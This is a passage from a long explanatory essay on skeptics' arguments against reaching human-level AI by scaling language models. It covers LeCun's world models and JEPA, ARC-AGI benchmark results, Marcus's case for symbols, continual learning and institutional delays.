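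Some of the correction also came from a person. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks the AI could not have done it without months of guidance from Alpöge. LeCun's argument still has some force where no checker or expert is available. The research agents of Kirgis and colleagues, for example, dropped their good ideas and got no error message showing that this was a mistake.

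### How much data does a four-year-old see?

LeCun often compares the text that trains a language model with what a small child sees. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports the version he gave in November. A large model trains on 20 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, at about three bytes each:

$$30 \times 10^{12} \times 3 \approx 0.9 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

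A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. About two million optic nerve fibers, a million from each eye, carry roughly one byte a second each:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

Both come to about 100 terabytes. (雷峰网's transcript gives 60,000 waking hours, which must be an error, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours.) Reading all that text would take a person about 400,000 years. LeCun concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

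Since the totals are about equal, the calculation can't show that language models have seen too little data. At most it suggests that what the child sees is more useful, and raw bytes are a bad way to judge that. By this count, an hour of looking at the ceiling provides 7.2 gigabytes of data, as much as 2.4 billion tokens, or about 24,000 novels. LeCun usually answers that redundancy helps, because a system can learn to predict only what has some regularity. That is true, but then the amount of learnable structure matters, and counting bytes doesn't measure it.

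Text also contains things that can't be learned just by looking. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it took humanity tens of thousands of years to get from retinal images to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. Russell was criticizing deep learning, which he thinks shows nothing like that process. His point is also a reason to value text, because a model trained on physics books starts with the concepts that took so long to form.

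People blind from birth receive almost none of these 100 terabytes, yet they reach full adult intelligence, so that much visual data can't be necessary. But they do hear, touch things and find out what happens when they push them. Their case is therefore compatible with a weaker version of LeCun's claim, that a mind needs some contact with the physical world, though perhaps not much.

"Text alone" is also outdated, since leading models now train on images too. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that the company trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes, and reports that its performance improves with more computing power. The model can turn a few photographs into a consistent 3D scene. These results come from the company selling the model, and a realistic scene doesn't prove that a model understands physics. But they suggest that scaling can work with visual data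 as it does with text, so LeCun needs a further argument for why generative models will learn the wrong things from that data.

### Does planning need a world model?

LeCun thinks the most important thing language models lack is a way to foresee what their actions will do. By a world model he means a system that takes the current state of the world, $s_t$, and an action under consideration, $a_t$, and predicts the next state:

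$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

With such a model, planning becomes a search. The system generates a sequence of actions, applies $f$ repeatedly to predict the result, scores that result against the goal, and does the same for other sequences before acting on the best one. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans, and too many long plans to try them all. People handle this by planning in levels. Someone going to Paris first chooses a flight, then decides how to get to the airport, and never plans the trip as a series of muscle movements. LeCun wants machines to plan in levels too.

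LeCun told Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. At Brown he said that almost none of today's agents can do it, and that this inability might make them dangerous.

"Completely" is too strong. A language model can correctly describe what happens to a glass pushed off a table, and it can write out two plans and compare their likely results. Formally, it is even a narrow world model, in which the state is the text so far and the only action is to add a token. LeCun regards the long written reasoning of recent models as a very inefficient workaround. He may be right, but the models still have the ability, and computation gets cheaper every year.

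GPT-6 Astra's symbolic descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 games are also direct evidence that language models can build world models for simple settings. LeCun could fairly reply that these games are small and consist of symbols.

Coding agents have a substitute for foresight, since they can run a program, see the result and undo the change. But nobody can undo a chemical plant explosion or a sent email. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for actions that are hard to reverse. Models sometimes fail to look ahead even in research done entirely on a computer. Astra, for example, set the token limit too low in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI.

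### Cats, dishwashers and teenage drivers

LeCun bases much of his case on everyday comparisons. A house cat can get to the top of a tall cupboard by bouncing off the wall and the furniture. At ECCV, he said that engineers can build robots physically able to do this, but none clever enough to do it on its own. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time someone asks. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still have no Level 5 car, one that can drive anywhere and in any conditions a person can.

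The claim about Level 5 was still true when LeCun repeated it in Seoul in October 2026. But Level 5 is a demanding standard, and Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within a limited area, already carry paying passengers. Waymo runs such a service in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. LeCun answers that the cars at or near Level 4 rely on a great deal of engineering, including hand-built world models, and not on imitating human drivers at scale. He acknowledges that companies such as Wayve are trying to learn driving end to end, but thinks they have not yet succeeded. So although driverless cars show that machines can drive, they are poor evidence that machines will learn to do so by scaling up a general learning system.

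The 20 hours are also misleading because they leave out the teenager's earlier experience. By 17 a person has been awake for about 90,000 hours, watching things move, dodging them, riding bicycles and sitting in cars. Driving lessons add about 0.02% to that. Language models also learn new tasks from a few examples after their long initial training. The teenager is therefore a good argument for extensive training on the physical world before practice begins, which is LeCun's own plan, but the example doesn't show that this training can't be generative.

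Robots are further behind than cars, partly because data is scarce. Gamble explains that the best data comes from people operating robots remotely, which takes a robot and a skilled operator for every hour recorded. Human videos are plentiful, but they don't record the actions as motor commands. Skills learned on one robot arm also tend to need considerable adaptation for another. Text never had these problems, so robotics could be years behind language even if the same methods eventually work for both.

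The dominant approach in robotics uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into motor commands and are usually built on a language model. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's phrase "completely useless". But the company Generalist trained on about 500,000 hours of physical interaction recorded by people wearing sensors, roughly thirty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If a robot still can't do an unfamiliar chore after that much experience, that supports LeCun's point that these systems learn inefficiently.

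More people are now working on the problem. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of research on language models. The next few years should therefore be a better test than the last few.

The cognitive definitions of human-level AI leave out motor skill, so clumsy hands alone wouldn't count against the extrapolation. LeCun claims that the robots fail because they don't understand their surroundings, which would count against it even under these definitions. When a robot drops a plate, though, it is hard to tell whether he is right, because weak sensors and bad judgment can cause the same failure.

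### How JEPA avoids predicting every detail

LeCun says he spent about ten years failing to learn world models from video because he was trying to predict pixels. His favorite example is a pen held upright. We can predict that it will fall when released, but not in which direction.

Suppose the pen always lands one unit to the left or one unit to the right, with equal chances. If a model has to predict a single position and is trained to minimize squared error, its best answer is zero, the midpoint, where the pen never lands. Predicting video this way produces a blur. The same model can be right every time if it has to predict only the pen's final height.

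A language model avoids the blur by giving each possible token its own probability. This method doesn't work for whole video frames, because there are about $10^{9{,}864}$ possible grayscale images of just 64 by 64 pixels. Modern video generators instead draw one plausible future at random. LeCun objects that they make up details, and that forcing a model to predict everything makes it worse at what matters.

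His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder $E$ turns an observation $x$ into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. A predictor $P$ takes that representation and an action $a$ and predicts the representation of the next observation, $y$. Training minimizes

$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2 + \Omega.$$

Because the error is measured between representations, the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict, such as the direction of the pen's fall, and keep the fact that the pen ends up lying flat. But the encoder $E$ could also drop everything and give the same numbers for every observation. The prediction would then always be perfect, and the model would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and the term $\Omega$ is meant to prevent it. In LeJEPA, a recent version, $\Omega$ pushes the representations toward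 a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction.

V-JEPA, a version for video, can detect physically impossible events because its prediction error rises sharply when, for example, an object vanishes. In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, the company released V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to plan how to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms, and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time. This is the most relevant result for his argument because the system plans with a learned world model and needed little robot data, but these tasks are much simpler than loading a dishwasher.

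The theory behind JEPA is also advancing, within limits. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that LeJEPA recovers the true variables behind what it observes, up to a linear transformation. The proof covers worlds that change according to fixed rules plus random noise, and among those, the guarantee holds only if the variables follow a bell curve. Real environments, such as kitchens, aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) treated the late-May preprints from LeCun's circle as support for the goal, but also as a sign that current models remain brittle.

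*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested a related idea, training a video model's internal representation to be predictable as well as accurate. It reports that this helped on videos unlike the training data. On familiar kinds of video, the effect was mixed for a smaller model and negative for a larger one, though each comparison of sizes used a single training run. These results fit LeCun's view that abstract prediction helps with new situations, but they also suggest that it can hurt performance on familiar ones.

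### What the October 2026 paper found

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) contains the result that attracted the most attention. The hypothesis, which researchers at MIT proposed in 2024, is that models trained separately on text and on images represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. The name refers to Plato, who held that the things we perceive are shadows of one underlying reality.

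The standard measure uses 1,024 images and their captions. An image model places the images in its representation space, and a text model does the same for the captions. For each pair, researchers list the ten nearest neighbors of the image and the ten nearest neighbors of the caption, then count how many items are on both lists. By chance, the average overlap would be about 0.1 out of ten.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the choice of training pairs matters more than size. A JEPA for text learns to give similar representations to two pieces of text. Two captions of the same photograph share the scene they describe, and the paper calls such pairs good views. Two damaged copies of one caption also share its wording, and the model wastes capacity on representing that wording. In their analysis, next-token prediction has a similar problem because it pairs the start of a document with its continuation,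 and the two share the author's style.

They prove that, in an idealized world, a text model and an image model that both train on good views of the same scenes learn the same representation up to a rotation, so the distances between items are the same in both. The experiments compared text models with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions.

| Text model | Parameters | Shared neighbors out of ten |
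|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Next-token prediction on the JEPA's texts | 109 million | 1.11 |
| JEPA with damaged copies of those texts | 109 million | 0.88 |

The small JEPA beat language models more than 600 times its size. Another JEPA with good views matched the next-token model's result with 42 times fewer training samples (21.6 million instead of 900 million).

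Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM*, quotes an AI influencer on X saying that LeCun had been right. Balestriero and LeCun's paper gives good reason to think that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn a representation of scenes. It is much weaker evidence about human-level AI, because the score measures agreement with one vision model. The JEPA can't hold a conversation, write code or plan. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover the JEPAs used as world models, which predict one representation from another and often take an action into account. LeCun's argument about planning depends on those JEPAs.

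The comparison with the large models has its own weaknesses. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024. In addition, two of the three texts for each web image came from an automatic captioner whose vision component had trained on pairs of images and text, so information from images reached the JEPA indirectly. In a smaller experiment, replacing those captions with a paraphrase written without seeing the image lowered the score from 1.07 to 0.60. The comparison between methods on identical texts avoids this problem, and good views still did clearly better, although Balestriero and LeCun tuned the settings only for the method with good views.

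The measure may depend on the size of the test. *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that agreement between text and image models weakens substantially when the test grows from about a thousand samples to millions. Balestriero and LeCun's lead also holds on a set of 5,000 images, but nobody has shown that it holds on millions.

A November follow-up, *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), is more relevant to the dispute about real signals. It extends the comparison to language models of up to 284 billion parameters, and the small JEPA still aligns better. It also tests the approach on physical simulations and on recordings of brain activity during sleep, the kind of noisy, continuous data LeCun has in mind. In these tests, the approach beat recent open-weight vision-language models fine-tuned for the task. In one version of the system, an ordinary language model reads the JEPA's output and answers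 the question. This fits LeCun's picture of language as the interface to another system, but the system could equally be seen as a language model with a better sensor.

The two approaches are also easy to combine in training. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) adds a JEPA objective to the training of language models. If that helps at scale, the companies LeCun criticizes can adopt it.

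### AMI Labs and LeCun's stake

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, and its stated targets include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. It has little to show customers yet. Michael Rabbat, its vice president of world models, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) says that even the partners and suppliers of such companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on, and suggests that the companies may be hiding their markets from competitors.

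LeCun gains if customers and investors believe that language models are a dead end, just as Altman gains if they believe the opposite. The October paper lists LeCun's company, AMI Labs, as an affiliation for both of its authors, and the firm behind Gamble's sympathetic interview has invested in the company. But LeCun held these views well before he had a company to promote. He set out his alternative in 2022 while working at Meta, where Kahn reports that his opinion of LLMs made him unpopular. This is good evidence that he is sincere, though he may also have become attached to an idea he has worked on for fifteen years.

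The lack of products is weak evidence against JEPA, because AMI Labs is only about a year old and its funding is roughly 0.14% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 alone. But nobody can yet point to a JEPA that does something economically important that a language model can't do.

### What would count against him?

More theorems won't change LeCun's mind, since he already grants that language models are good at mathematics. It is hard to find a result that he couldn't credit to a world model instead. If a language model controlled a household robot well, he might say that training on video had made it a world model. If it planned well by running a simulation it had written, he might say that the simulation was the world model. Both descriptions could be accurate, but then "LLMs will never get there" would be a claim about what to call the system, and the extrapolation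 from today's products would still hold.

His own examples make better tests if people fix the terms in advance. One could have a model trained mainly to predict tokens, including tokens that encode images and actions, control a robot in a kitchen it has never seen. If the robot cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher about as reliably as a ten-year-old, with no remote operator and no practice on that task, the result would refute his claim about common sense in the physical world. A car that learned to drive end to end, without a hand-built world model, and then adapted to a new country after 20 hours of practice would refute his claim about learning speed.

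A cheaper test could use industrial sensors, which are AMI's market. Researchers could give a JEPA and a generative model the same power plant recordings and computing budget, then ask each to choose control settings in conditions that neither had seen. If the generative model did at least as well across many plants, the case for abstract prediction would lose most of its practical importance. *Platonic Reasoning* suggests that the JEPA might do better, but it tested understanding of signals, not control.

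At Brown, LeCun said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. If AMI Labs produced nothing by 2031, that would count against JEPA, but language models could still fail for the reasons he gives.

His concession on code and mathematics leaves open an indirect route to human-level AI. AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, so language models might help invent the architecture that replaces them, even if he is right that they can't reach human level themselves. People who expect human-level AI soon could then be right about the date even though he was right about the architecture. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method, their attempts fell far short of the human one, so for now people still have to supply the ideas.

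## What do other skeptics think is missing?

Not all skeptics share LeCun's view that AI needs a new kind of world model. François Chollet thinks a high test score reveals little about how well a system learns. Gary Marcus doubts that neural networks can be reliable in unfamiliar situations. Richard Sutton, Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy object that models stop learning once people start using them. Others accept most of the trend but expect slow-moving institutions to delay its effects.

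### Intelligence as efficiency at learning

Chollet defined intelligence in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* summarizes his definition as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. Under this definition, skill at chess or contract law alone doesn't count as intelligence. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares a skill to a road someone can drive on and intelligence to the ability to build new roads.

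The paper's full formula uses algorithmic information theory, but its core is roughly an average, over many tasks, of

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Priors are the information a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the information it gets from the task. Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from the practice ones. Suppose two systems with priors worth 100 units both master the same game, one after 100 actions and the other after a million. They are equally skilled, but the faster learner scores about 5,000 times higher.

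This challenges the second condition of the extrapolation, that the score measures a general ability. If developers raise scores by giving models more practice, skill and practice both increase, so their ratio may not. Scores can then rise for years without any gain in what Chollet calls intelligence.

### Three versions of the ARC test

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test to measure this efficiency. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so broad knowledge from internet text should help little. Version 2 has the same format with harder rules, and version 3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions.

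| Version | Released | Early language-model score | Best score by late November 2026 | Time until a model passed 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | 98.5% | about six years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 95.8% | about 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 100% | about five months |

Version 1 remained hard for AI models until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 made 1,024 attempts at each task in its expensive setting, using 172 times as much computing power as in the cheaper one. That cost about $4,500 a task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 a task, nearly 390 times cheaper.

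Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts on version 2 and took a median of 2.2 minutes. A 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams, whose programs had to run on a tight computing budget. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winner reached 24% at about $0.20 a task. The defining technique that year was the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution to one task, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to improve the next proposal. Commercial models with far larger budgets soon scored much higher, with Gemini 3 Deep Think reaching 84.6% at $13.62 a task in early 2026.

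When version 3 came out, Chollet said that rapid improvement on it would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Models from more than one company improved rapidly within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% in early September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

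Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet responded to the result by bringing his AGI forecast forward, and said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted. In 2024 he had argued that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years.

His technical objection was narrower, and it may still be right. In late 2025, Chollet wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Much of the progress on his tests since 2024 has come instead from reasoning at answer time and better handling of memory. Someone who doubted in 2024 that bigger text predictors would generalize could therefore have been right and still have been surprised by how much AI products improved.

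### How Astra compares with people

To set a human standard for version 3, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play. It counts each player's actions, because an efficient learner should need few of them to discover how a game works. The standard for each level was originally the second-best player's count. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could distort this, so ARC Prize switched to the median player's count. When its reasoning was preserved between requests, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median player. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

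People are still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed, or roughly $18 per completed game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than a thousand completed games, and the test set contains only a few dozen. The gap is therefore more than tenfold, though if computing costs keep falling fourfold a year it would close in about two years. (ARC Prize also priced the electricity that a player's brain uses, at 0.6 cents a session. The fair comparison would then be with Astra's electricity and not its list price.)

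Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting and 35.2% with reasoning off. Turning reasoning off also raised the cost from $26,098 to $49,791, presumably because the model makes more moves when it reasons less.

### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize counts only the actions a player takes inside the game. Chollet's formula also includes prior knowledge in the denominator, and Astra has an enormous amount of it. Margondai and colleagues note that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen. A model that trains on 30 trillion tokens reads roughly 200,000 times as much. Keeping facts and language out of the games reduces this advantage, but developers may still have had their models practice on thousands of similar games. Human players have also had decades of practice with the world, and many with video games, so nobody knows how to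 set the denominator fairly for models or humans.

A second reason for caution is that success on one version has been a poor predictor of success on the next. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 and 7.78% on version 3. Part of that drop occurred because the test software discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported that the same model beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2% with settings that kept the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But Inkling 2 Small, a November model from the company Thinking Machines, also dropped from 81.7% on version 2 to 2.55% on version 3.

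ARC Prize builds every version of its test around things that current models can't do, so a launch score near zero is almost certain even if models are learning more efficiently each year. Low launch scores therefore don't show that models learn each test and nothing more. A better check would be to test models on games that were written after the models were finished and never screened against AI. Rising first-attempt scores on such games would be good evidence of the ability Chollet wants to measure.

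Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, gives another reason to doubt that test scores reveal ability. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI doesn't reason as people do and how researchers could measure it better. In a 2025 study, she and her colleagues asked models to solve simple ARC-style puzzles and state the rule they had used. Some models matched people's accuracy when they got the grids as text, but they relied more often than people did on superficial shortcuts that happened to work. Astra's notes on its games record how objects interact, which is encouraging, but nobody has published the same analysis of those notes.

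The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation. It would then have the same difficulty as Epoch AI and METR with work that no program can grade.

### Marcus and the case for symbols

Marcus's objection is older than language models. In the 1990s he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees 0110 copied as 0110 and 1010 as 1010 will probably copy 1111 correctly. The network tended to answer 1110. Training had only ever adjusted the connections to its last output digit toward 0, so they never learned to produce a 1. A symbolic program avoids this problem because it can represent the rule "output equals input" with a variable that stands for any number.

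Today's models copy numbers without difficulty because their training data is full of copying. Marcus argues that a wider training set lets a model handle more situations, but that it will still fail unpredictably in those that differ enough from the data. He wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

A much-discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple seemed to support him. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and reported a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Lawsen replied that the models ran out of room to write such long answers, and that they did well when asked for a program to print the moves.

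That exchange gives each side some support. A system that understands the puzzle should be able to carry out the procedure, and the models couldn't do so reliably by themselves. But writing the program shows that they knew the rule, and a program is the kind of symbolic component that Marcus recommends.

There is some direct evidence that hybrids help. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a purely symbolic solver, with no neural network, that searches for short programs to explain the examples in an ARC task. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks of version 2, at $0.000035 a task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, though large commercial models now score three times as high.

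A team led by Jens Lehmann built Tycho, a system for version 3 in which a language model writes a program that simulates each game, tests the program against earlier observations, and uses it to plan. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July, five weeks before Astra came out, at a cost of $2,986.

Marcus was right that neural networks would need explicit symbols and exact checking to be reliable at hard reasoning. The clearest evidence is Lean, an entirely symbolic system without which few people would have trusted 17 million lines of proof about the Riemann hypothesis.

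The same results weaken any inference that language models are therefore the wrong route. The companies gave the models a code interpreter and a proof checker, and the models learned to write the symbolic parts themselves, without having to be redesigned around symbols. In ARC Prize's main tests, Astra didn't have a code interpreter and invented its compact notation in ordinary text. The extrapolation is about products, which can include any tool a model can operate.

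The current dispute is over robustness, which Marcus calls "THE key question" about Astra's symbolic models. A program does exactly what its text specifies, but a language model can choose the wrong program or misread the situation the program is meant to describe. Astra scored much lower on ExploitBench for newer flaws, which suggests that it still does better on familiar problems.

### Sutton on learning from experience

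Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Scaling enthusiasts often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in September 2025 Sutton told Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, that language models rely heavily on human knowledge because they learn what a person would say. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

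Sutton thinks language models lack experience, by which he means acting, observing what happens, and adjusting. Training on text corrects a model when it fails to predict the author's next word, whether or not the author was right, but gives it no feedback on whether its advice worked. He regards goals and feedback from the world as the basis of intelligence, and thinks that understanding a squirrel's intelligence would take us most of the way to understanding a person's.

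Go is the best precedent for his view. DeepMind's 2016 AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and the later AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, surpassed it. But Go can be simulated perfectly and every game has an undisputed winner, so AlphaZero could easily play millions of games, while a system learning medicine this way would have to practice on patients.

Language models now also learn from consequences, through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked, and their earlier training to imitate human text gives them sensible things to try. A network without that training would almost never write a valid proof by chance, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Imitation therefore looks more like a useful first stage than a dead end. Sutton could answer that people still choose the tasks and that the models stop learning once they are released.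 The second is a serious limitation.

His alternative also has a problem. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn if training never stops. In one experiment, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of image, then two others, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a far simpler model achieves. Continually resetting a few of the least-used units largely prevented the decline. The fix worked on small networks, but that doesn't show whether it would preserve what a large language model already knows.

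### Why models don't learn on the job

Patel came to a related objection by trying to use language models for his own work. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context and learn from their mistakes. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each make one attempt and leave. The teacher gives each new student, who has never touched the instrument, notes on what the last one did wrong, but no notes would be good enough to teach someone to play.

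At that point he thought 2032 was a reasonable estimate for when AI would learn on the job as easily as a person can, across office work. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told him in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents lacked, among other things, continual learning, computer use, and better handling of images and sound. Agents have become much better at using computers since then. They still lack continual learning in the full sense, and in July 2026 Margondai and colleagues still listed it among the abilities missing from deployed models.

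Developers have built several substitutes. A model can use everything in its context, the text it can take into account at once. When the context fills up, a technique called compaction replaces the older part with a summary. Agents also write notes to files and look them up later, and some products keep the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

These substitutes can be very effective over a few hours. The two harnesses in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 tests differed mainly in what the model could remember. According to The Next Web, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none" when the harness preserved its state, and 62.7% at maximum reasoning when it had only its notes. On games it solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens when its state was preserved. Memory mattered more here than extra reasoning, which supports Patel's diagnosis. But ordinary engineering provided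 that memory, which fits less well with his timeline.

A year in a job is much longer than a game. Suppose an agent handles 50,000 tokens per working hour and has a context window of a million tokens. In a 2,000-hour year, it would handle 100 million tokens and fill its context about 100 times. If it summarized its context each time, and each summary kept 99% of the details that mattered later, then $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the earliest ones would survive the year. At 95% per summary, less than 1% would. Exact notes in files avoid this loss if the agent knows what to write down and remembers to look. Such notes work well for facts like a client's address, but they are a poor way to store the kind of feel a saxophonist acquires.

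The more fundamental solution is to change the parameters as the model works. But the same parameters store many skills, so training on new material can damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study material from a passage and then train on it. The model answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the raw text alone. As it trained on more passages, it did worse on questions about earlier ones.

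Companies also improve their models by learning from many users at once. Between early July and mid-November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, a new version about every six weeks. If many users run into the same weakness, developers can train the next version to correct it. But that doesn't teach the model how one particular office works, and it depends on people at OpenAI deciding what is worth learning.

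People disagree about whether human-level AI needs continual learning. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that long contexts and broad training might be enough for most of the economic value, and that developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway. But under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a model without continual learning falls short of human level. Patel expects a solution to have sudden effects, because thousands of copies of a model could each learn a different job and then pool what they had learned. If he is right, extrapolating the current trend overestimates progress until continual learning is solved and may underestimate it afterward.

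### When institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how soon the effects arrive will depend more on changes in how people and organizations work than on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, where they pointed out that factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

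Simple arithmetic shows how strong such delays can be. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of a project by a factor of $s$ and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Suppose AI can do the work that takes up 70% of the time needed to develop a drug, and the other 30% is spent waiting for patients to respond in trials. If AI does its share ten times faster, the whole project goes 2.7 times faster. If AI does its share instantly, the project still goes only 3.3 times faster. Beyond a certain point, better AI barely speeds up development unless someone also changes how trials work.

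This objection is about consequences. Even if all four conditions of the extrapolation held and a model could match people at nearly every mental task, hospitals, courts and most firms could still work much as before. The objection counts against predictions of a transformed economy by 2030, and against definitions of human-level AI that require businesses to have put it to use. Their essay makes one claim about capability, that a "growing chasm" separates performance on verifiable tasks from that on open-ended ones. OpenAI's figures on delegated work give this claim some support, but the size and growth of the gap are uncertain.

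*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, suggests that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true, and argues that superintelligent AI would change too much for the comparison with ordinary technologies to hold. One weakness of the analogy with electricity is that a motor couldn't help reorganize the factory. AI that could do every office job could also plan its own adoption, or run new companies that compete with those slow to adopt it. It would still have to wait for clinical trials, building permits and elections.

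People have so far adopted generative AI quickly by historical standards. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 39.4% of US adults under 65 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the figure for personal computers three years after they appeared. Work is changing more slowly, with the share of US workers doing at least some of their work with AI rising from 16% to 21% in the year to late 2025.

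Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, goes further than Kapoor and his colleagues. He views AI as an economic and social phenomenon, and calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an October interview, Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He also calls the young people at AI companies who worry about superintelligence naive. Some of them may be, but that doesn't affect whether the measurements are right.

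### What the AAAI survey asked

Skeptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics.

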